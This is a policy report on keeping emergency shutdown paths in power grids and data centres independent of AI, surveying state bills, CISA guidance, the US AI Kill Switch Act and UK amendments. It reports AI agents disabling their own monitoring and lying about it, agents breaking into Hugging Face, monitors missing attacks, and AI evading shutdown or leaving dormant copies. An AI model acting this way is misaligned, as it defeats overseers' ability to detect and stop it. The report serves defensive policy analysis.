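# Proposals and mandates to keep shutdown-critical control paths free of AI

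## What does it mean to keep a control path free of AI?

Power grids, waterworks and chemical plants need ways to stop equipment that has become dangerous. Someone presses a button, or a relay trips automatically, and a switch opens. People then keep the surrounding services going until they can safely restart the equipment. The owners of such plants have begun to add AI to this machinery. Here, AI means machine-learning systems, including large language models and the software agents that run on them. Governments and researchers have responded by proposing that some control functions stay free of AI, independent of it, or at least workable without it.

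Part of the concern is that stopping an AI system that has escaped human control may mean cutting off the computers, networks and electricity it runs on. If AI also operates those, the people trying to stop it depend on the thing they want to stop. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five things an AI system operating worldwide would need: data centres, networks, robots, factories and a power supply. Gruetzemacher describes containment as taking some of these away, but concedes that shutting down computing clusters and networks only works if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control.

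*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, argues that once AI is part of power grids, communication networks and the financial system, switching it off may be impossible without enormous damage to society. The switch may not work, and even if it does, using it may black out a hospital.

An AI system can become hard to switch off without being hostile. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on why "just unplug it" may fail, lists dependence among the properties that cause this, and notes that dependence can grow by accident or through human choices, regardless of the system's capabilities. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in "growing dependency", according to a report listed in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

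How much the grid's own switches matter depends on where the dangerous AI is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward while the AI stays in data centres. If the AI has spread to personal computers, the paper leaves open whether shutdown is feasible at all. One last resort it suggests studying is shutting down parts of the electrical grid, which would depend heavily on the people or systems that control the breakers.

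### From the sensor to the office

Engineers call the computers and devices that run physical processes operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. In a substation, for example, a sensor measures the current in a line. A controller, a small rugged computer, compares the reading with a limit and signals a circuit breaker to open if the current is too high. The controller also reports to a control room, where operators monitor many substations and can send commands. Some of the data then goes to the company's business network, where planners use it.

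The Purdue Model, a common map of these layers, numbers them from 0 (the equipment) to 5 (the business). The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a voluntary guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies, and the cyber agencies of six other countries. The table includes both established and potential uses of AI.

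| Level | What is there | How AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that act on the process, such as valves and switches | They supply data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Some modern ones run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
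| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, with databases of past readings | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows; other tools search OT and IT data for anomalies and threats |

Language models are used mostly at the top levels, often on exported data, while smaller predictive models do the work below. That somewhat eases the worry about AI controlling switches, but the level 1 task of maintaining a known safe state is very close to a shutdown function. CISA also notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in, which may need an internet connection to work, so an owner may acquire AI without really deciding to.

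The level numbers are also a poor measure of influence. A model at level 3 doesn't operate any switches, but an operator under pressure may simply do what it recommends. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, among other uses. The US Department of Energy is funding tools closer to direct control of the grid. Its Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

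### Disconnecting a data centre, link by link

A shutdown-critical control path is the whole chain of sensors, decisions, communications, switches and people that has to work in an emergency. It must stop the dangerous system, sustain essential services in the meantime, and restore normal operation afterwards.

A grid operator might receive an order to disconnect a data centre because an AI system there is out of control. The operator would confirm the order and open the breaker that feeds the site, but must not cut power to a nearby hospital on the same substation. Some days later, the operator would reconnect the data centre.

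A shutdown order depends on someone noticing the problem, and AI already does some of that monitoring. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to follow its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. Its monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight.

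A monitor can miss things, and an agent can also switch it off. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. In the first, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other, an agent removed a program's link to the monitoring system and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI says both agents took routine coding instructions as permission, but it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. Whatever the reason, the grid operator in the example would receive no order.

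If the order does arrive, the operator has to confirm that it is real, for example by calling the agency back on a known number. AI might screen the calls, manage the phone network or summarise incoming messages. Losing such a tool would delay confirmation by some minutes, but a tool that misbehaves could drop a genuine order or pass on a forged one. *SoK* (2026), a paper on how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, lists research questions that apply well to this step: who exercises effective control in normal operation and under stress, where control passes between people and AI, and how far operators can override the AI during an incident. None of these can be settled just by checking that the procedure names a human.

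Before opening the breaker that supplies a data centre, the operator needs to know how disconnecting it will affect the rest of the grid. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, and dropping that much demand at once raises the grid's frequency and changes the power flows on nearby lines. Conventional programs can calculate these effects, but an AI assistant may give an answer sooner. If the assistant wrongly predicts that a hospital will lose power, the operator hesitates and the data centre keeps running, even though all the switchgear works.

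The command itself then travels from the control room to a controller in the substation, and from there to the breaker. A model in that controller could hold the command back as an anomaly. It could also report an open breaker when the breaker is still closed, which is worse, because nobody would try again. (Data centres usually have batteries and generators of their own, so the grid breaker may not finish the job anyway.)

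AI companies also have a stop link. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built to keep working when other systems fail, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before that decision, staff have up to half an hour to rule out a false alarm. The AI monitor also comes before the stop system in this process.

OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. Gruetzemacher says that any automatic cut-off for AI should likewise default to disconnection if something compromises the mechanism. That default is sensible for the data centre, but for the hospital, disconnection is the accident to be prevented. The stop and sustain jobs therefore need different defaults.

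To keep the hospital supplied, the utility may have to move load from one transformer to another, and it might leave that to a model running in the cloud. The cloud provider might run that model in the same data centre that the operator has just disconnected. This is an ordinary case of the circular problem, and it requires no rogue intent in the tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two ways in which such trouble can reach several services. In common-mode failure, a shared weakness brings them down under similar conditions, for instance when the hospital's building controls use the same cloud service as the utility. In the other, disruption in one service contributes to failure in the next, as when the utility loses its balancing model and overloads the transformer that feeds the hospital. A second cloud provider would help with the shared weakness, but not with the hospital's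 dependence on one transformer.

Reconnection is the last step in the chain, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat would bring back the original danger. A contained system might have left dormant copies of itself that restart on news that restrictions are easing. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that two people physically authenticate before large energy systems restart after an emergency shutdown. In the example, an AI tool that restores supply after faults might treat the open breaker as another fault and close it, whereas losing the tool would only slow the restart.

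### Four things a rule can demand

To protect this control path, a regulator can ask for exclusion, independence, fallback or demonstrated operation. People easily confuse these requirements, but a utility can meet one while failing another.

Exclusion means that no AI takes part in the function. A utility could meet this requirement by removing every model from the decision to open a breaker and from the controller that carries out the command. But the command still crosses a network, and an AI security tool guarding that network could block the command as suspicious traffic. The tool could therefore keep the breaker from opening, even though it has no part in the decision or the controller.

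Under a standard of independence, AI may operate nearby, but its failure or misbehaviour cannot block or alter the function. A separate wire from the control room to the breaker would meet this standard, as would a handle at the substation with someone close enough to pull it. One of Gruetzemacher's proposals takes this approach. It would require all large-scale power generation and distribution to keep a physical rapid shutdown, under human control, that no cyberattack alone could bypass. This protects only the ability to open the breaker. The model would still balance the hospital's supply, and operators may have no way to turn it off and keep the supply running.

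With a fallback, AI takes part in the function, but operators can switch it off and still have conventional automation (fixed rules that engineers wrote and can inspect) or manual control. CISA recommends a fallback for any process that uses AI. A fallback works well when an AI tool stops running, because everyone can see the failure, but less well when the tool keeps running and gives bad answers, because somebody has to notice them first. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need, so a system may have a manual setting that nobody on shift knows how to use.

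Demonstrated operation closes that gap, because it means people have performed the function in a test with the AI off. For example, a shift crew might switch off the balancing model and keep the hospital supplied by hand for six hours. This is much better evidence than a written procedure. But in such a test the model shuts off on command, probably on a quiet day, so a utility could pass every year and still have a breaker that a misbehaving model could block. In this case, a sensible regulator would probably want the breaker to be independent of the AI and the hospital to have a fallback that has been tested in practice.

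### What counts as AI

All four standards depend on what the rule-maker means by AI. CISA uses a definition from a US federal statute, under which an AI system is a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, this definition also covers a lot of old equipment. For example, a controller that opens a breaker above a set current makes a decision that influences a real environment.

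CISA's category of AI that does not learn includes "ladder logic automation routines and a class of safety instrumented systems". Ladder logic is a way of programming industrial controllers with rules laid out like a wiring diagram, such as "if these contacts are closed, switch on that output". A safety instrumented system is a dedicated set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. If a law banned AI from emergency shutdown and used this definition, it would require some plants to remove the protection it was meant to preserve. CISA does not aim to do this. In its guide, it concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, and says only that owners may apply the guide to older automation too.

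Banning machine learning while allowing fixed rules avoids the absurd result, but some cases remain hard to classify. A small pre-trained model in a level 1 controller may never change after installation, so a vendor could call it fixed. But no engineer wrote its rules, and possibly no one can read them, so the ban should cover it. Linear regression, which CISA treats as a traditional statistical method rather than machine learning, also derives its coefficients from data, but an engineer can check the resulting formula on one page.

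A ban on AI at run time would not cover ladder logic that an AI agent wrote, because the finished program follows fixed rules. CISA expects increasingly sophisticated devices that use AI to engineer and modify control. Whether an AI-written program counts as conventional automation depends on whether an engineer has actually reviewed it and whether the AI can still change it.

The scope of a ban matters as much as its definition of AI. CISA calls an OT system or network "AI-enabled" if it contains at least one AI component. A ban on AI-enabled systems could therefore cover a whole plant because of one maintenance model, even if the plant's emergency shutdown runs on separate wires and relays. Banning AI only inside a breaker's controller would be too narrow, because it would miss an AI security tool on the network that could prevent the breaker from opening. The rule has to name a function,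 such as opening that breaker, and cover everything that could prevent it, including the network and the controller's power supply.

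## What have governments and researchers proposed for AI in critical infrastructure?

In early 2025, Montana came close to guaranteeing that people could take back control of infrastructure from AI. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced as SB 212, was mostly about protecting private computing from government restrictions. But one section covered any critical infrastructure facility that an AI system controlled, even in part. Whoever deployed the system had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". When carrying out a full shutdown, they had to consider what it might disrupt. They also needed a risk management policy that included a fallback for running the facility without the AI, and they had to test the policy and review it every year.

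This was a fairly good rule. It covered keeping the service running as well as stopping the AI, and it defined AI as "machine learning-based", so it didn't apply to ordinary relays. But it didn't require the means of disabling the AI to be independent of it, so the command could have travelled over a network that the AI managed. It also required a test only of the policy, which a utility might have done through a tabletop discussion without anyone touching the controls.

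### How Montana lost its shutdown duty

The version the Montana Legislature enacted requires only a risk management policy, which the deployer writes after deploying the system, with no deadline. The policy must be reasonable and must consider the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised standard. If the deployer already has a plan under federal requirements, that is enough. A power company could let a model run its switching, write the policy months later and still comply, even if nobody on its staff knew how to take back control.

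The duty also covers less AI than before. It now applies only to "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the act does not define "consequential decision". The act exempts cybersecurity, firewall and networking tools. It also exempts chatbots that make recommendations, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. The duty therefore doesn't cover an AI firewall that blocks the command to open a breaker or, if it has such a policy, a chatbot that gives the operator bad advice about opening the breaker.

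Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested the change, but the amendment in the Montana Legislature's records gives no reason for it. The Senate's energy committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025 and passed the amended bill on 25 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Creating the Right to Compute Act* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports the senator's general view that most states were going in the wrong direction on AI "because of fear-mongering", and that the result was "unfair to business". Zolnikov may have thought the shutdown duty too burdensome for business, or may have been responding to objections at the hearing.

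The amendment also changed the act's list of compelling government interests, which has had less attention. Under the act, any government restriction on private computing must be narrowly tailored to such an interest. MultiState explains that this is the strictest test American courts apply, and that the government has to prove its case. The first version listed making sure that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The enacted version lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana agency could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but it would have to argue that the ability to shut down these systems is a compelling interest, which the first version had settled.

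The text now in force, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), contains neither a shutdown mechanism nor compulsory annual reviews, although Western MT News reported that the signed law included both.

Taylor Barkley defends the law in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley prefers risk policies because they can change with best practice, whereas technical mandates fix today's assumptions in law. That would be a fair complaint about a statute that specified a particular kind of switch, but the deleted section named no technology. It required that people be able to take back control of the plant and keep it running, an outcome that seems unlikely to go out of date. Barkley would also rather punish harmful conduct than restrict tools, but punishment comes after a blackout,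 when it is too late to create the fallback.

### The bills that followed Montana's

None of the bills modelled on Montana's restores the duty. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, or HB 392, was at first somewhat stricter on paper. An operator's risk policy had to conform to the NIST framework, to another recognised standard and to federal regulations, while Montana's deployers need only consider such guidance. The version that came out of committee in June 2026 lets operators choose between NIST and another standard. In neither version did the Ohio General Assembly's drafters require a way to switch the AI off. (Both states cite a standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, so Ohio seems to have copied Montana's wording without checking it.)

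Ohio's bill lists the "continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure facilities" among the interests that can justify a restriction. That would give a future fallback rule a stronger legal basis than it would have in Montana. The full House had not passed the bill by August 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page.

The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) publishes for state legislators, keeps the right to compute but removes the risk policy requirement, leaving no duty on operators. The bill mentions the risk policy only in its list of government interests, so a state that passed it could ask for such a policy later but would not yet have done so. New Hampshire's HB 1124 has the same list, as the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124* (2026) shows. Legislators sent HB 1124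 for further study instead of passing it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026).

### California moves from a ban to human approval

In 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833, and CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The first declared an intent to prohibit AI "from making a plan or executing a plan on critical infrastructure". Such a ban would have excluded AI very broadly, even from drawing up a maintenance schedule. But the first version only stated an intent, and later versions called for human oversight instead.

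The July 2025 version of the bill required a person to monitor in real time any AI system that a state agency used to run critical infrastructure or control access to it, and to approve each plan or action before it took effect. The bill did not cover private utilities. It also made a large exception: if the agency's own oversight staff decided that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. An earlier draft had limited the exception to existing systems that a pause would destabilise. Waiting for a person is more disruptive when a system acts faster, so the exception would probably have covered many of the systems whose mistakes do damage before anyone notices.

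Another weakness of approval is that people can only approve what the AI proposes. If a model fails to recommend disconnecting a data centre when it should, the reviewer has nothing to review. SB 833 did not require agencies to have any way of working without the AI in that case.

No legislator voted against California's SB 833, which passed the Senate 37–0 and an Assembly committee 15–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). It then stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which postponed a hearing in August 2025 and held the bill again on 13 August 2026. A hold this late in a session usually kills a bill. Cost may be part of the reason. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that the bill might cost state agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first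 year and $2.6 million a year afterwards on six staff and their training and software. The state fire department said that people already oversaw its AI tools, but it could not say what this oversight cost.

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 1011, which covered electric and gas utilities. At first, the bill required utilities to let qualified staff override automated decisions, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). By May, it instead instructed the state's utility regulator to write standards for human review by 2028. It would also have let the regulator ban a model that harmed safe, reliable or affordable service.

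An earlier draft of SB 1011 addressed well the common worry that human approval turns into a rubber stamp. It required reviewers to have relevant expertise, and enough time and information to judge the AI's output. They had to be free to reject it without being penalized, and no performance target or workflow could make rejection impractical. The May amendments, which GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows line by line, deleted these conditions. They left a duty to have enough staff for "meaningful" review, with the regulator deciding how many that was.

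The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's definition of AI was so broad that it would cover power plant controls, outage management systems and other technology that utilities have used for decades. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) reports this objection and gives the bill's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The objection has merit, and the federal definition that CISA uses has the same flaw, but Montana's phrase "machine learning-based" would have fixed most of it. Two large utilities also opposed the bill. Unions sponsored it to protect jobs as well as the grid. McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

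### Voluntary advice from the cyber agencies

While the state bills were losing their technical requirements, CISA and its partner agencies included similar measures in their voluntary guide of December 2025. According to a disclaimer at the end, the guide imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

CISA's firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can produce plausible but false information. It is unclear whether "such as" includes the small predictive models that some local controllers already run.

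For control in general, CISA tells owners to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but does not ban it. It warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Where AI is changing the control logic, CISA therefore suggests requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor's reading conflicts with the model's output.

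CISA recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance what triggers it, such as the model's output falling below a performance or safety threshold, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA also wants staff to learn to check the AI against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration and their own senses. These checks matter because an operator will rarely switch off a tool that seems to be working.

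Some of the advice is about purchasing. Contracts should let the operator decide when a vendor's AI features are on, and buyers should ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

The guide also includes a form of independence between the plant and the AI, although CISA presents it mainly as cybersecurity. CISA prefers that the plant push data out to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. A maintenance model that only receives readings can still give bad advice, but it cannot hold back a command to a breaker.

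The guide is voluntary, so it has no effect on an owner who ignores it, but an owner who puts its vendor terms into a contract can enforce them without waiting for a legislature. The guide is weaker on demonstrating operation without AI. CISA recommends thorough tests of the AI and training to maintain manual skills, but neither shows that a shift can run the plant for a day with the AI off.

### A bright line for generative AI

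Companies that make industrial control equipment have helped draw up more definite limits. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a working group of suppliers, including ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. The International Society of Automation, an engineering body, brought the group together to support research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The briefing is not an official position of the society.

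The group sorts control systems by how bad a failure would be. The top level includes safety-related equipment in nuclear plants, and grid control systems whose misuse could start a cascading blackout. At this level, generative AI, such as a language model, may advise the operator but may not act alone. A person whom the group calls the "command broker" decides what to do. The same rules apply at the middle level. Generative AI may take limited actions by itself only at the lowest level.

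Other machine learning may act autonomously at all three levels, and at the top level it may take control of an action instead of the operator. The briefing lists advanced safety instrumented systems, which handle emergency shutdown, among the uses for this kind of machine learning. The bright line would therefore allow a neural network to trip a reactor, though it would bar a chatbot from doing so.

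The group's reason is determinism. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. The group thinks machine learning can meet this standard but generative AI cannot.

A trained network may repeat the same error every time it meets some combination of readings that nobody tested, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. The briefing also describes machine learning that keeps learning in use, so the system in operation is no longer the one that was tested. Language models would be unsuitable even with less randomness. CISA notes that engineers usually build the randomness in, so they could reduce it, but the more consistent model would still produce false information.

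In one of the group's own fictional examples, a grid operator named Jim follows an AI assistant's advice and uses a machine-learning forecast to set a limit for a car-charging station. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw too much power, and the line feeding them disconnects. The power goes off even though a human made the decision and the forecast came from the kind of AI that the group trusts. The group proposes adding software checks and live data from the grid.

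Determinism still makes it much easier to find the cause of a failure, because engineers can reproduce the fault. The group also wants specialists to deliberately attack both kinds of AI before anyone uses them at the top two levels.

The most useful idea in the briefing may be an old one from critical control systems. Engineers found that digital replacements for simple circuits contained too much code to verify mathematically (some put the limit at about 20,000 lines). For certain very high-impact systems, they surrounded the complicated controller with a simple logic device that they could test completely and that kept the controller within set bounds. Engineers could do the same with a machine-learning model. The safeguard would be independent of the model as long as the model could not change the device's settings or cut its power. The device would enforce only the limits that engineers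 thought of, but because it only has to stop the plant, not run it, a short list of limits on temperature, pressure or current often provides much of the protection needed.

### Falling back to a weaker AI

A proposal called "safe fallback" is meant to address growing dependence on AI. Regulators would require AI providers to prepare a quick way to switch from a dangerous model to something safer for each important use. The fallback could be conventional software, but the initial suggestion is an older, weaker and more trustworthy AI.

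Suppose a utility uses a provider's newest AI model to balance its load, and the provider gets credible reports that copies of the model are helping with a cyberattack. The provider would switch the utility's requests to the previous model. It would already have adapted the instructions for the older model and tested the switch. People would watch the system more closely until engineers had dealt with the threat. This fallback is comparable to the backup power that hospitals already have to keep.

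Safe fallback would make it much easier to decide to switch off a model. Officials will hesitate, perhaps for too long, if disconnecting it blacks out part of a city, but they probably won't if it only makes forecasts slightly worse for a week. Safe fallback could therefore do more to make shutdown practical than a manual procedure that everyone is afraid to use.

Falling back on an older language model is very different from CISA's advice to return to conventional automation or manual control. The suppliers' bright line would also prevent the older model from acting alone on the most critical systems, because it is still generative AI.

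The older model might not be available or safe when the utility needs it. Two models from one company may share training data, software and servers, so whatever corrupted one may have affected the other. If the grid operator has disconnected the provider's data centre, both may be unavailable. A utility could avoid some of these problems by keeping the older model on its own computers. For work that people can no longer do quickly enough, a weaker model may be the only way to keep the power on for the first few hours. It is a sensible first fallback if conventional or manual control comes next.

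### The proposals against the four standards

| Proposal | Exclusion | Independence | Fallback | Demonstrated operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212, first version | No | No | Yes, to human control | Partly: deployers test a policy |
| Montana's enacted law, Ohio HB 392, ALEC's model bill | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 833, first version | Yes, even from planning, but only as an intent | No | No | No |
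| California SB 833, July 2025 | No, but a person approves most actions | No | No | No |
| CISA's guide (voluntary) | Language models, from safety decisions | Partly: data flows out, with no standing path back | Yes, to conventional or manual control | No |
| Suppliers' bright line | Generative AI, from acting alone at the top two levels | No, though the simple guard device would provide it | No | No |
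| Safe fallback | No | No | Yes, possibly to a weaker AI | Partly: providers test the switch |

Excluding AI can remove safety benefits as well as risks. California's utilities use AI to find equipment that might start a wildfire and to spot smoke on camera, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that early results are good. SB 833's original ban on AI in planning could easily have covered these tools. A narrower ban would avoid most of this loss, because AI can spot smoke without controlling a breaker.

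A fallback way of running a complicated grid costs money and may never match the AI's performance, but it doesn't have to. In an emergency, a utility can accept higher losses, dirtier generators and some customers without power, as long as the hospital keeps its supply. Montana's first version might have been easier to defend if it had specified which services had to continue and for how long.

None of the proposals clearly requires a test in which people run the service with the AI off, perhaps because the test could cause an outage. Utilities could reduce that risk by starting in a simulator, then testing one substation on a mild day, and only later running a whole control room without AI for something like 72 hours. Even the easy early tests would show which manual skills the staff had lost.

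## Would emergency switches for AI data centres work without AI?

Some proposals would use emergency switches in data centres to stop the AI running there. These switches could work without AI, as a circuit breaker does. But neither the American bill nor the British amendment on the subject requires them to, and AI developers are meanwhile giving AI a larger role in stopping AI systems.

### The American bill

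In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress. It would require large developers to maintain a "technical capability" to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down altogether. CISA would write the detailed rules.

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It does not cover firms that only rent out buildings or chips, so the order goes to the developer rather than to whoever controls the power supply.

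The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include an AI hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with its own shutdown, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

The incident must also happen outside "structured testing", which may leave a gap. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A developer could argue that the bill doesn't cover such a break-in, although an attack on another company is hard to call a controlled test.

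The bill barely specifies how the order reaches the developer or what device then stops the model. Developers would have to report an AI's sabotage of a shutdown instruction within 15 days, but they would not have to build a switch that the AI can't sabotage. A shutdown program maintained by an AI agent could satisfy the bill, at least until CISA wrote a stricter rule. The bill also doesn't require drills.

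After a shutdown, the developer would confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order, and CISA would check by audit, telemetry or inspection. Telemetry (a system's automatic readings of its own activity) is poor evidence if the AI may have altered it. An on-site inspection would be more convincing but slower, because an inspector would have to travel there.

The bill better addresses how a shutdown would affect everyone else. CISA would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier model, a requirement much like the "safe fallback" proposal. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But CISA would not have to act on either point, and a utility that uses the model would have no duty to prepare.

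A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. This seems right, because a developer can recover from a mistaken shutdown more easily than the public can from a rogue system that kept running during an appeal.

The U.S. Congress record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page shows it in committee. Rep. Ted Lieu wanted it passed this year because of unauthorised hacks by AI models, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

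### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more complete switch in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's cyber rules for essential services, would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the amendment, according to Computer Weekly.

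The regulations would have to cover most of the chain. Data centre operators would install whatever equipment was needed to comply and provide secure channels for the Secretary of State to use. Regular exercises would test whether operators could receive and carry out an order. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming.

If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these requirements, officials could close the premises or turn systems off themselves. This comes closer to independence than anything in the American bill, because an official at a switchboard can turn systems off without the operator's software.

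But a secure channel, such as an encrypted line, may still run over a network that AI manages, and an operator could pass every exercise with that AI working normally. The regulations could fix this by requiring a telephone or radio link that works without AI, and by requiring operators to hold some exercises with the AI tools off.

The amendment also defines an emergency narrowly. AI must have helped to compromise the network or information systems behind essential services, and this must pose a catastrophic risk. The AI must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. This definition seems to exclude an unreleased model that escapes from a developer's tests. The Secretary of State would also have no practical power over an American data centre, even if a model running there was attacking British hospitals.

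The amendment's list of catastrophes includes large-scale disruption to essential services, which closing a big data centre could itself cause. The amendment doesn't require the providers of those services to prepare for such a closure.

The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The amendment evidently wasn't added to the bill, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

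The Cabinet Office's objection is right about AI as a whole, since no British switch could stop every model in the world. The objection is weaker against closing one data centre in Britain, which is all the amendment would allow. The government still intends to pass the bill, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, mentions no shutdown power. It instead promises an amendment with a commitment to review whether government services should come under the new rules.

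The government has proposed a slower power of its own. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a clause under which the Secretary of State could order essential services to disable a supplier's goods or stop using its services, if they put national security at risk. A minister could use this power to make a water company switch off a vendor's AI tool, which might help more than closing a data centre abroad. But the order must allow reasonable time to comply, and ministers would normally consult first, so the power is better suited to removing a risky product than to stopping an attack.

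Another amendment, Baroness Kidron's "red lines" clause in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would require developers of certain AI services to show that the services are incapable of evading shutdown. The UK's AI Security Institute would have to approve the services before release. An independent switch would matter less if developers could show that a service can't evade shutdown, but it is very hard to prove that an ability is absent, since a test may show only that the model didn't resist during that test.

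### Cutting the power

Texas already requires much of the equipment that an emergency switch would need. Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, covers sites that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect to the grid after 2025. Before such a site connects, its utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the site's load when the grid operator has to cut off customers because supply can't meet demand.

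The grid operator gives the order, the utility passes it on, and switchgear at the utility or the site cuts the power. The law doesn't require this chain to exclude AI or work without it, because its purpose is to keep the grid running during emergencies such as winter storms. An out-of-control AI would not trigger the order while power supply is plentiful. The same breaker could stop that AI, but someone would need legal authority to open it for that purpose.

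Under the law, the Texas grid operator can have a large customer either reduce its load or run its backup generators during a shortage. Either step relieves the grid, but a data centre on backup power could keep running an AI. An order to stop the AI would therefore have to cover the site's generators and batteries as well as the utility's breaker.

In November 2026, NERC, which writes the North American grid's reliability standards, filed standards for "computational loads", such as data centres, with the US energy regulator. These standards also exist to protect the grid. Grid engineers have good reason to worry about data centres that disconnect without warning. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load in northern Virginia disconnected within moments of a line fault, when the sites' own equipment switched them to backup power. An order to stop several AI data centres at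 once could disturb the grid in the same way, so operators would probably need to disconnect them in stages.

Older NERC standards offer a useful model for relaying a shutdown order. Utilities and power plants must generally follow a grid operator's instructions, unless doing so is unsafe or physically impossible. Whoever receives a spoken instruction repeats it back. Two trained people with a working telephone can do this without AI, as long as AI doesn't run the telephone network. But these standards don't require anyone to disconnect a data centre because of what its models are doing.

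### The developers' own brakes

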